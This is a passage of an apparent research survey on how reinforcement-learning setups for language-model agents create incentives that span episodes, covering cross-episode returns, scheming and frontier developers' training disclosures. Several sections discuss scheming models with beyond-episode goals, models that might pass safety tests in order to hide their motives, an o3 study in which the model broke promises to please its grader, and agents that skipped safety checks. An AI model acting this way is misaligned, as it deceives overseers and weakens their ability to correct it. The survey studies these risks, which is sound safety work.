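The agent did best on every task when it saw only reflections, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused. On Sokoban, the agent that saw only records did worse than GiGPO, even though it trained on the cross-episode return. Evidently, crediting early attempts with later reward was not enough on that task, and the agent also needed a usable account of what had gone wrong.

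LaMer kept its lead over ordinary training when the researchers added boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper. At the hardest settings, it was ahead by 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper. In ALFWorld, a household game, they trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on those and two others. On the two new chores, LaMer succeeded at 81.0% of tasks for cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and 50.2% of tasks for moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. But it had a similar lead on cleaning objects, one of the chores used in training, at 90.2% compared with 67.9%. LaMer therefore produced a better household agent, but not necessarily one that is especially good at unfamiliar chores.

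Training took about twice as long as with GiGPO. Independent attempts can run at the same time, whereas each attempt in a trial must wait for the one before.

### Testing on games the model has never played

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test of generalisation in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They use their method, ORBIT, to train a model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and then test it on two it has never seen, a maze and Mastermind. In Mastermind, the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. The model plays three episodes of each game with the full transcript in its prompt and no instruction to reflect.

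The reward is the number of episodes it wins, and GRPO gives the entire trial one advantage. This is cruder than LaMer's return, because a win in the first episode also earns credit for actions in the third, which could not have contributed to it. Even so, ORBIT did better in the third episode than ordinary training on the same five games:

| Success rate in the third episode | Maze | Mastermind |
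|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% | 27% |
| Reward from single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

The ORBIT model also explored more of the maze after a failure than the original model did, but ordinary training produced most of that increase without the longer return. After losing the first episode, the original model visited 1.6 new squares in the second, the model with ordinary training visited 4.1, and the ORBIT model visited 4.7. In Mastermind, only the ORBIT model improved on the original.

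ORBIT's results also hint that models may do worse on the first attempt in order to do better later. Larger models did much better than smaller ones in the third episode but only slightly better in the first, where the largest, with 14 billion parameters, sometimes did worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may spend the first episode gathering information. But they chose each model's checkpoint by its third-episode score, which could produce the same pattern by favouring checkpoints that happened to be weak in the first episode.

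### Does the longer return cause the improvement?

Unlike an ordinary agent, an agent in these experiments can see its earlier attempts, and its return includes rewards from later ones. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences. Its agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia, then reflect and try again without being told whether the first answer was right. Each answer earns its own reward, and later rewards count in full towards earlier attempts.

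Average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 46.0% with this return and 43.5% with ordinary training. When the researchers kept the repeated attempts and reflections but set the cross-episode discount to zero, accuracy was 43.8%, so almost all of the benefit in this setting came from crediting early attempts with later success.

They also tried ignoring the rewards from the first two of four attempts, as in E-RL². This lowered accuracy on all seven sets but raised it from 41.3% to 43.2% on an eighth, which requires longer searches. That fits the idea that early rewards help except where they discourage necessary exploration.

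Much simpler agents, however, can learn to explore without any training incentive to prepare for later episodes. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) trained small agents with memory on tasks such as a row of three slot machines. The agents kept exploring, with no appreciable loss in performance, even when the cross-episode discount was zero. An agent that is unsure which machine is best picks more randomly, and this randomness gives it the information it needs. So exploring early and exploiting later doesn't show that an agent was trained on reward from later episodes.

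### A successor that rewards improvement

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed *MAGE* to make agents optimize mainly for their final attempt. It rewards each attempt for its improvement on the one before. If three attempts have results R₁, R₂ and R₃, their rewards are R₁, R₂ − R₁ and R₃ − R₂. These add up to R₃, so only the final result would count.

But this cancellation works only without a discount, and MAGE uses 0.6. If the discount applies as in LaMer, the first attempt's credit is

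R₁ + 0.6(R₂ − R₁) + 0.36(R₃ − R₂) = 0.4R₁ + 0.24R₂ + 0.36R₃

The first result still has the largest weight. MAGE therefore reduces the incentive to do well immediately, but doesn't remove it as E-RL² does.

Yang and colleagues trained agents on three familiar tasks and two games against opponents. An opponent keeps the same strategy throughout a trial, so the agent can use early games to find its weaknesses. These are the success rates in the final episode:

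| Task | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| WebShop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |

In this comparison, LaMer does worse than GiGPO on Sokoban and WebShop, although it did better in the original experiments by Jiang and colleagues. Both teams used the same 4-billion-parameter model, but here it reasoned at length before acting, a mode Jiang and colleagues had turned off. LaMer's advantage may therefore depend on the setup. MAGE started slowly, as expected, and its success rate rose over successive attempts from 41% to 77% on Sokoban and from 66% to 100% on WebShop.

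### Task reward that stops with the trial

If each attempt counts as an episode, these methods give the agent an incentive that spans episodes. The agent has a memory of its earlier attempts, so what it does in one can improve the next, and its return includes the reward for that improvement. The game-playing agents trained with Random Network Distillation had no memory of earlier episodes.

However, those agents' non-episodic return consisted of novelty bonuses, whereas LaMer and its successors reward only task performance. They keep no record of novelty, and an unusual move earns nothing unless success accompanies or follows it. An agent might explore widely on its first attempt at MineSweeper because the information helps it win the second, but it has no incentive to leave anything unexplored to save the discovery for later.

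The return also stops at the end of the trial. On LaMer's third attempt, it includes only the reward from that attempt, so exploring to help a fourth would add nothing to the return. The next trial starts with an empty memory. Even if an agent found a way to leave itself a note, the return for writing it would not include rewards from later trials.

An agent that learned to use one attempt to help the next may keep doing so when it gets more attempts than in training. Duan and colleagues trained RL² agents on two episodes per maze. When they let the agents continue for three more, the routes stayed at 43 to 44 steps, still shorter than in the first episode. Xiao and colleagues' search agents kept improving beyond the number of attempts they were trained on.

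Adding novelty to a return that spans episodes would be straightforward. If LaMer also gave a bonus for reaching new states, a first attempt would get credit for 0.6 of any bonus earned in the second. But LaMer, ORBIT, MAGE and the search agents don't include such a bonus, and the count, surprise and diversity methods don't credit a bonus to earlier rollouts, so none of them combines the two, though other methods may. The JAMEL paper comes closest, but only with a suggestion for future work.

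## Indirect ways training can favour payoffs beyond the episode

LaMer trains an agent to look beyond the episode if each attempt counts as an episode, but not if the whole trial does. These two cases correspond to two meanings of "episode" that Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes in *Scheming AIs*.

### One long episode or several short ones

The intuitive episode is any natural-seeming unit that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. When a language model answers a question, the episode ends once the model emits an end-of-sequence token. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that the model's own behaviour therefore determines how long the episode lasts.

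The incentivised episode is the span over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training starts on 1 January and finishes on 1 July, this span can't exceed six months, because nothing that happens later can affect an update. It can also be far shorter:

| Training | Intuitive episode | Incentivised episode |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on mathematics problems | One rollout | One rollout |
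| LaMer | One attempt | Up to three attempts at the same task |
| Random Network Distillation | One game | Continues past "game over", fading with the discount |

A LaMer trial, including its resets, is a single episode in Carlsmith's sense. Training penalises the model for ignoring the third attempt while making the first, but never for ignoring the next trial while making the third.

The two kinds of episode are easy to confuse. When a language model learns to predict text, its computation on one token also feeds into its predictions of later tokens, so training shapes that computation to help with both the current prediction and later ones. A developer who treated each token as a separate episode could wrongly assume that the model had no incentive to plan ahead.

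The distinction matters for scheming, which Carlsmith defines as performing well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for the AI itself or for other AIs. This strategy only makes sense for a model with a beyond-episode goal, one that depends on what happens after the incentivised episode. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understands its situation. Training rewards a LaMer agent for giving up an early win to learn something for its third attempt, but this would not explain an agent giving up reward on its third attempt to help with the next trial.

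### Why training doesn't usually reward a sacrifice

Carlsmith imagines an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The same model plays every day, so giving would earn far more over the whole run. Even so, policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO generally don't favour giving.

Suppose half of all days begin with a gift, and the agent, which can't tell which days these are, gives half the time. Its average reward is 5.5, which serves as the baseline:

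| | Reward for keeping | Advantage | Reward for giving | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a gift | 11 | +5.5 | 10 | +4.5 |
| After no gift | 1 | −4.5 | 0 | −5.5 |
| Average | 6 | +0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |

Carlsmith was unsure whether lucky days could reinforce giving, at least early in training. A single lucky day can, because giving after a gift has an advantage of +4.5. But a gift raises the reward for keeping by the same amount, so over many days the luck cancels out and only the extra point for keeping remains. GRPO removes the luck more directly. If every rollout in a group starts from the same situation, they all receive the same gift, and it cancels out like any other bonus the whole group shares.

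### Notes left for later rollouts

A language model agent might leave a file or a note in shared memory for later agents. Suppose that writing a note takes time and so lowers an agent's chance of finishing its task from 60% to 50%, but raises the next agent's chance to 90%. Agents that write notes do worse on average than the others in their group, so GRPO makes note-writing less likely. In the next group, every agent reads the same note and the average rises to 90%, but GRPO computes their advantages only relative to one another. Training would therefore discourage note-writing even though it greatly raises the total reward.

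For training to reinforce the habit of writing notes, a note has to survive and raise later rewards, and training has to credit some of that reward to the actions that produced the note. EMPO²'s tips survive and raise later rewards, but training doesn't credit that reward to the actions that produced the tips.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes what can go wrong without that credit. Its system monitors an AI agent for signs of attack, keeping a running memory and making a judgement at each turn. When the reward for a memory update depended only on the current judgement, the system discarded information that would matter later, such as the early stage of an attack that only becomes exploitable several turns later. The researchers fixed this by also crediting each update with the results of later judgements, giving less weight to more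 distant ones, which in Carlsmith's terms made the incentivised episode longer.

Notes can also change an agent's later behaviour even when nothing rewards that effect. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents from five models wrote notes after a user made a one-time request, and 69% to 94% of the notes recorded the request as a standing rule. After a user asked an agent to stop requesting confirmation, the agent's note also led it to skip safety checks that it could have run by itself. Careless generalisation is enough to explain this, without assuming that the agent was trying to control its future behaviour.

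A shared memory could favour some notes over others without any change to the model's weights. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AIs pursue, considers a memory that every running copy of a model can read and edit. Notes that lead the model to preserve or copy them would tend to spread, whether or not they help with the task. The essay describes current discussion of this process as quite speculative.

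### Selection among whole training runs

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such selection can favour sacrifices that ordinary training ignores. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the inputs it will face later.

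Their main test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward but reduces the next move's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero so that agents would maximise only the current reward. Each agent had a single parameter, which set its probability of defecting. With an ordinary policy-gradient method, the agents almost always learned to defect, as intended.

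The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate, even though the selection step used only each agent's most recent reward.

This happened because an agent's recent reward depends partly on its previous move. An agent that has been cooperating for a while scores 0, and one that has been defecting scores −0.5, so copying the top scorers tends to mean copying cooperators. Selection over a longer period can have the same effect. Cooperation also appeared when Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a method that maximised total reward over several moves, but not when the total covered only one move.

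Another experiment simulated a news service in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and affected how likely they were to return. A small network learned to predict what users would click. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the network accurate sooner but also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Among networks with an accuracy below 60%, it caused less change than ordinary training. The extra change appeared only in more accurate networks, which suggests that a learner must be fairly capable to benefit from changing its audience.

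None of these learners was a language model, and the largest was a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The experiments show that selection can create this incentive, but not how strong it would be when developers train a language model.

Selection between versions of a language model can favour preparation for later rollouts only if the versions differ in how much they prepare, each benefits from its own preparation, and the developer chooses between them using a score that reflects that benefit. Lin and colleagues did something close to this when they picked ORBIT checkpoints by their success in the third episode, although ORBIT's return already covered all three episodes. But picking one version out of eight provides at most three bits of information, while ordinary training can adjust a model's weights thousands of times. Carlsmith expects such selection to be much weaker than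 gradient descent in many cases.

Developers also discard or retrain models that behave badly in tests, so being kept is a payoff beyond the episode. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a test that offers a high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that pursues only reward accepts the offer and reveals its motivation. A model that pursues influence after training may refuse, so the developers could keep it. Such a test can favour the second model only if earlier training has already produced one and the developers can't tell it apart from a model that refuses for good reasons.

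### Swapping environments as a remedy

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every move. An agent that cooperates benefits the next agent instead of itself, so cooperation no longer helps it compete. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping usually reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training. But with only ten agents and selection after every move, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

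Context swapping did not work in the news simulation. Once the copies had developed different audiences, a network that suited one audience might not suit another. Swapping made learning harder for networks trained without population-based training. When population-based training was used, the users changed about as much with swapping as without it.

A similar remedy for language models would have to move memory files between separate training runs. Moving them between rollouts in the same run would achieve little, because those rollouts share weights and any benefit would still go to the same model.

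### Value estimates that include later episodes

Averaging past rewards can also favour sacrifices by accident. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate, again with a discount factor of zero. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. When an agent keeps cooperating, most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves, so its average reward for cooperating reflects mostly good situations. If it defects for a while, most of those moves follow other defections, and its average reward for defecting falls. In some runs, the two estimates stayed close for 50,000 moves.

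To get this result, the researchers had to start the agent just after a cooperative move and give it an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. Context swapping also stopped the agents from settling on cooperation. The effect seems fragile, but it shows that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour with every algorithm.

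A more direct way to include later episodes is to keep using a value estimate when the environment resets, as Random Network Distillation does. In the earlier example, an agent has a 60% chance of success if it writes no note and 50% if it does, and the note raises the next agent's chance from 60% to 90%. If the estimate for the next rollout counts with a discount of 0.9, the two options are worth

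0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 without a note

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.31 with a note

and training favours the note. If the estimate drops to zero at the boundary, the values are 0.6 and 0.5, and training favours skipping it.

For this to work, the value network must also be able to detect the note, for example because the next prompt contains it. GRPO has no value network, so this can't happen with GRPO unless developers add one. With PPO, a programmer could accidentally make it possible by treating the next task's prompt as a continuation of the previous rollout.

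### Could a novelty bonus create lasting curiosity?

A model might also come to care about later episodes without any incentive to do so. One of Carlsmith's examples is an AI scientist that, during training, develops the goal of understanding as much about the universe as it can. A novelty bonus could conceivably have a similar effect. A model that wants to find new things in the current rollout and one that wants to find new things in general may behave identically during training and earn the same bonus.

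Goals don't obviously come with time limits. If a model learns to solve mathematics problems in five minutes, its goal might still include getting a problem solved after the five minutes are up. Carlsmith adds that a model might not represent time in calendar terms at all. A limit of 100 clicks, for example, may not correspond to any particular number of minutes in the real world.

Carlsmith also considers whether training could stretch a short-term curiosity into a long-term one because a scheming model would score better. Gradient descent makes small changes that improve the reward, so each small increase in the time horizon would have to raise the reward, which seems doubtful. By analogy, no tiny change to the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend time with their family would make them devote their life to the distant future. Still, Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, because intuitions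 about what many small changes can achieve are unreliable.

The main counterargument is that training penalises long-term goals when they reduce the current reward. A model given five minutes to solve a problem would get no reward if it spent them writing a letter urging humanity to solve it within a century. Developers can also create such choices deliberately, for example by offering a model some gold coins now or more later and training it not to wait. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, a model with a long-term goal might take the coins now to hide that goal. With most novelty bonuses for language models, however, a model has no obvious way to give up novelty in one rollout to gain more in another, so ordinary training would do little to remove curiosity that extends beyond the episode.

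Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, challenges the idea that agents learn to want their reward at all. Suppose someone rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it, but it doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward unless the robot was already having them. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't establish that they want reward, since it equally favours agents that want something that reliably goes along with it, such as a tidy room. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their overriding aim.

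Turner's argument is a reason to doubt that a model will want the bonus itself, but the model could still come to want novelty. If curiosity leads to the rewarded action, the reward strengthens curiosity, just as the robot may come to care about tidiness. The effect therefore depends on what earns the bonus. A model can't see Song and colleagues' table of answer counts, so it can't deliberately choose the answer with the lowest count. The bonus is more likely to strengthen specific habits, such as trying a diagram or, in a badly designed method, switching languages, and these need not involve any interest in what happens after the response. An agent with a memory like JAMEL's can tell what it has already tried, so training it on novelty could more plausibly produce something like general curiosity.

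Turner was analysing agents that start reinforcement learning without knowing what reward is, and acknowledged not having worked out how language models differ. They have read about reward in their training text, so thoughts about it could be there to strengthen from the start. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that a model's beliefs about reward can come to matter more during training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from two points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained copies on invented documents describing what the grader, the automatic process that scores the model, rewards. In the test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise:

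| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. This is good evidence that training can make a model aim for its grader's approval, at least in some situations. The experiment doesn't show whether the model valued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also doesn't show whether a curiosity bonus would produce lasting curiosity, because it didn't involve novelty or reward in later episodes.

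### Have language models traded present reward for later episodes?

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model across several attempts and then directly tested whether it would give up reward in one episode for more in a later one. LaMer's weaker first attempts may reflect such a trade-off, but the agent also had less practice at them.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* comes closest. Its agents used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and one of their tasks was to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. They earned more for reaching the goal quickly. Each map lasted for 30 episodes on average, so finding a good route early could pay off many times. The value estimate continued from one episode to the next but stopped when the map changed. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the map scores 1, the results were:

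| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Later episodes count, longer memory | 0.67 |
| Later episodes do not count, longer memory | 0.41 |
| Later episodes count, memory a quarter as long | 0.12 |
| Later episodes count, longer memory, but a new map after every episode | −0.05 |

Counting later episodes helped here, unlike in the same paper's slot-machine task, but only with enough memory and a map that stayed the same. The researchers measured total reward and where the agents went, not whether an agent knowingly accepted less reward in one episode to earn more in another. The higher score could also come from agents making better use of what they happened to see. All the training data came from random play, so the agents didn't have to explore during training.

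*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) studies the related problem of longer-term planning, using agents that run a simulated buying desk and have to manage customer retention, supplier reliability and working capital. Planning for a delay within one simulated business is evidence of foresight, but it is different from sacrificing reward in one episode to benefit another.

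A direct test could let a LaMer agent give up a little reward to leave a note that would help with the next task. If the agent left the note on its third attempt, and a similar agent trained on single attempts did not, training across attempts would have produced a concern for later episodes that the agent's return never rewarded.

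## What frontier developers disclose about exploration in training

Almost all the evidence on novelty and diversity bonuses comes from research papers about small models. Evidence on whether such bonuses have shaped the most capable models has to come from what developers publish about their training. DeepSeek provides the most detailed recent evidence, and its recipe for a model released in September 2026 mentions no reward for novelty, rare answers or variety among attempts. Nothing below confirms such a reward in Moonshot AI's Kimi models, GLM-5 or the research agent Step-DeepResearch, though the evidence on them is thinner. None of this shows what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Qwen, MiniMax or Mistral do.

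### DeepSeek varies the tasks

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a deliberately conventional training method. DeepSeek trained the model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, and finally distilled more than 40 specialised models into one. The company introduced no new algorithm for this stage and attributes essentially all the improvement to its tasks and environments, which became more numerous, more varied and easier to check.

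The recipe DeepSeek describes uses varied problems but includes no extra reward for solving one in an unusual way. The "well-established practices" it allows for could conceivably include a diversity bonus. But DeepSeek gives the formula for its length penalty and describes how it rewards the model for building tasks, so it would be odd to leave out a bonus that mattered.

DeepSeek trains its model to build tasks, each consisting of a problem, an environment to work in and a way of checking the result. It rewards the model for making these tasks difficult and correct. For coding tasks, several agents attempt a draft, and another agent reads their attempts to look for errors and loopholes. If a goal is too easy or too hard, a repair agent adjusts it. When every rollout in a group fails, the developer can therefore make the task easier instead of rewarding unusual failures.

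DeepSeek's system also keeps a record of past rollouts. Whenever a new training run reuses a task, the new rollouts provide evidence for rechecking the task's quality. A rollout can therefore affect which tasks later rollouts face, but DeepSeek does not describe giving a rollout credit for that effect. The task builder may be a partial exception. If DeepSeek measures difficulty by letting agents attempt the task, the builder's reward depends on rollouts that come after its own, somewhat like SAGE's reward for a skill, which depends on the next task.

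The model also trains inside several scaffolds, which are programs that give it tools and manage its work. DeepSeek then merges the weights of models from different runs and starts new runs from the merged model. This combines improvements from separate runs, so the training uses variety without rewarding any single rollout for it.

The earlier and larger models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) came from a similar process. DeepSeek trained specialists with GRPO, using settings close to those in its previous work. It then used on-policy distillation in place of a mixed-task reinforcement learning stage. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns to match its teachers' probabilities for each token. In the most thorough reasoning mode, the prompt includes an instruction to write out "every intermediate step, considered alternative, and rejected hypothesis". This encourages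 exploration within one response, but the model gets no separate reward for the number of alternatives it considers.

### Penalties for long answers

Both DeepSeek and Moonshot add a reward term that can work against exploration. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each response loses

min(C, k · ℓ/L)

where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, C is the largest possible penalty and k depends on how much effort the prompt requests. DeepSeek compares responses only with others at the same effort level and subtracts their average reward.

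Suppose all four responses to a problem are wrong. With k at 0.1, L at 10,000 tokens and a cap too high to matter, the advantages would be:

| Reasoning tokens | Penalty | Advantage with the penalty | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.05 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 15,000 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0 |

Training then favours the model that gives up soonest. In the same group, Song and colleagues' bonus would favour whichever wrong answer the model had given least often. DeepSeek's effect stays small because the formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it would raise the first advantage from +0.10 to about +1.07.

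DeepSeek's penalty shrinks exponentially as the requested effort rises, and users can choose effort levels of 50, 75 or 100. If every 25 points divided the penalty by e (about 2.7), the penalty at 100 would be 14% of the penalty at 50. Users who choose a higher level therefore get behaviour that DeepSeek trained with more room to search.

Moonshot uses a different rule, which the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls Toggle. Training alternates between a phase with a token budget for each problem and a phase without one. In the first phase, the budget applies only to problems where the model's average accuracy is above a threshold, so it doesn't cut short the search for solutions to hard problems.

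Suppose three of the four rollouts in a group are correct, but one of the three is over budget. If 75% accuracy is above the threshold, the rewards in the budget phase are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The long correct rollout gets an advantage of −0.5, the same as the wrong one. In the other phase, it gets +0.25, like the other correct rollouts. If its length came from an unusual method, training discourages that method in the budget phase and encourages it in the other.

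Moonshot introduced the alternation because models trained under rigid budgets often couldn't use extra tokens when later given them. In its tests, Toggle shortened output by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance, mainly by reducing repeated checks and mechanical calculation. This suggests that typical answers didn't get much worse, but average performance can hold steady while the model loses rarer solutions.

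Toggle also has a lasting record, because Moonshot sets each problem's budget from the lengths of correct responses at the start of training and then keeps it fixed. Those early rollouts therefore influence the rewards of much later ones. But the record concerns length, and no early rollout gets credit for raising the budget for later ones.

### Exploration in the Kimi models

For Kimi K2.5's general reinforcement learning, Moonshot samples several responses per problem and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, as in GRPO. It also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it, whether the advantage is positive or negative. Moonshot's stated reason for this limit is stability, though researchers sometimes loosen such limits so that rare tokens can become common faster. The rewards come from automatic checks, token budgets and models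 that judge qualities such as helpfulness and relevance.

Kimi K2.5 can also direct a swarm of agents that work in parallel. To train this ability, Moonshot wrote tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limits on steps and tool calls, such as searching many independent sources. The prompts never tell the model to divide the work, but training reinforces doing so because it succeeds more often on these tasks. The training method for the swarm, called PARL, builds on the general algorithm but may add rewards of its own, so it could include a novelty bonus even though none is listed for the general algorithm.

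Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. According to a technical commentary, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine versions, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, then distilled them into one model. A rollout that exceeds its token budget gets a reward of −1. Moonshot also varied the scaffold from task to task, and the scaffold's modules can include memories and subagents. A memory module could let one rollout inform another only if its contents persist between tasks, and the commentary doesn't make clear whether they do. The commentary covers only three parts of a 47-page technical report, so it is weak evidence about anything it omits.

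### Longer episodes

The clearest change in recent training is longer rollouts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how language models learn which actions deserve credit, reports that agents often take 10 to 100 or more turns per task. In one software engineering setup, rollouts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

A rollout this long can contain several tries at the same problem within one episode. A coding agent might run a program at turn 10, see it fail, and use the error message to fix it at turn 40. If the task succeeds, GRPO gives the failed run as much credit as every other step. LaMer needed a cross-episode return to link separate attempts in a similar way, but here the ordinary return covers both tries. The agent therefore has an incentive to gather information it can use later in the task, though the return still ends before the next task begins.

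*GLM-5* (2026) presents algorithms that let a model learn continuously from varied, "long-horizon" interactions, which could mean either one long task or a return that spans several tasks. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) explicitly treats each research task as one episode, and a judge scores the finished report after the episode ends. Step-DeepResearch uses PPO, whose value network could in principle carry value into the next task, but treating each task as its own episode implies that value does not carry over. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models avoid such estimates and use the complete return of a finished response instead.

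Waiting for the longest rollouts to finish leaves hardware idle, so DeepSeek and Moonshot pause unfinished rollouts, update the model, and let the new version continue from the same point. If a rollout then succeeds, training can reinforce tokens that an older version of the model wrote, but only those in the same rollout. DeepSeek ignores tokens that are too out of date.

The disclosed recipes compare as follows:

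| Model | Date of report | Disclosed methods that affect exploration | What outlasts a rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* | December 2025 | PPO with scores from a judge | The return doesn't, since each task is one episode |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | February 2026 | Limits on probability changes, alternating token budgets, tasks that favour parallel work | Token budgets from early rollouts, but not the return in the general algorithm |
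| *GLM-5* | February 2026 | Varied and long interactions | "Long-horizon" doesn't settle it |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | June 2026 | GRPO specialists, length penalties, an instruction to consider alternatives | GRPO's return doesn't |
| Kimi K3, from the *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* commentary | July 2026 | Token budgets, varied scaffolds | Possibly a memory module |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | September 2026 | Adjusted task difficulty, varied scaffolds, length penalties | Evidence about task quality, but not the return |

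The sampling temperature during training would also help indicate how varied the rollouts were. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's reasoning tests and the Kimi K2.5 tests used a temperature of 1, but training may have used a different setting.

### Research by company staff

Staff at Meta, Microsoft Research, Tencent and Kuaishou co-wrote some of the papers on bonus methods described in earlier sections. These papers show that researchers at large companies have built and tested such rewards, sometimes with considerable computing power, but not that a product team adopted them. Companies publish many methods that never reach a released model, and researchers often work on public models so that outsiders can repeat the experiment.

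DeepSeek says it used GRPO to train the DeepSeek-V4 specialists, so that algorithm has gone from a research paper to a released model. A similar statement about a released model would show that a novelty or diversity bonus had done the same. Without one, a paper by Meta employees is evidence about Meta's research but only weak evidence about its products.

### Why an undisclosed bonus is possible

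Technical reports omit many details, and distillation makes the omissions harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's teachers came from different stages of development, and their training procedures differed between domains. A diversity bonus for one mathematics teacher would be a small detail in such a system, but it could still influence the final model. DeepSeek's distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so a teacher that spreads its probability over several methods could pass some of that spread on.

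A developer could also reward originality through its grading criteria, without adding a separate bonus. DeepSeek and Moonshot both use models to judge tasks that can't be checked automatically, and these judges follow written criteria. If a criterion for creative writing favoured an unexpected approach, the model would be rewarded for a kind of novelty. Unlike a count bonus, this reward would not require a record of what the model wrote before.

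Developers also have commercial reasons not to disclose these bonuses. The more useful a bonus is for keeping a model's attempts varied, the more it would help competitors, and the stronger the reason to keep it private.

The more a developer discloses about training, the more its not mentioning an exploration bonus suggests that none was important. DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash's rewards in detail and attributes the gains to data, so the omission is fairly good evidence that no bonus contributed much. For a developer that releases only test results and safety evaluations, the same omission would be almost no evidence either way.

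### How much larger frontier training is

Most published tests of these bonuses use models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, games or simulated shops. The largest models with published recipes are far bigger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one of the smaller models that compete with them, with 375 billion parameters.

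Total size exaggerates the gap somewhat, because these models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, while the usual test model uses all 7 billion of its parameters. Measured by parameters used per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are about 7 and 15 times larger than the test model, compared with about 230 and 400 times by total parameters.

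In the largest relevant test, Li, Zhang and colleagues used DARLING to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which improved in both quality and variety. This is good evidence that a diversity reward can work on models much larger than those usually tested. But each response was a single answer to a writing task or general request, so the experiment has little bearing on agents that work for a hundred turns, or on bonuses that rely on a lasting record.

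Keeping a lasting record of what a model has tried may suit frontier training less well than small experiments. Song and colleagues' table of answer counts is useful because the model attempts the same problems hundreds of times. While training and testing Kimi K3, Moonshot created about 51 million sandboxes, the isolated computers in which agents work, from 1.5 million starting images, an average of 34 per image. If each image represents about one task, the model attempts a typical task in only two or three groups of 16 rollouts, so a per-problem count would include few earlier attempts. A record shared across tasks, like MERCI's network, could still build up, but a step might then earn a smaller novelty bonus because a similar-looking one had appeared in an unrelated task.

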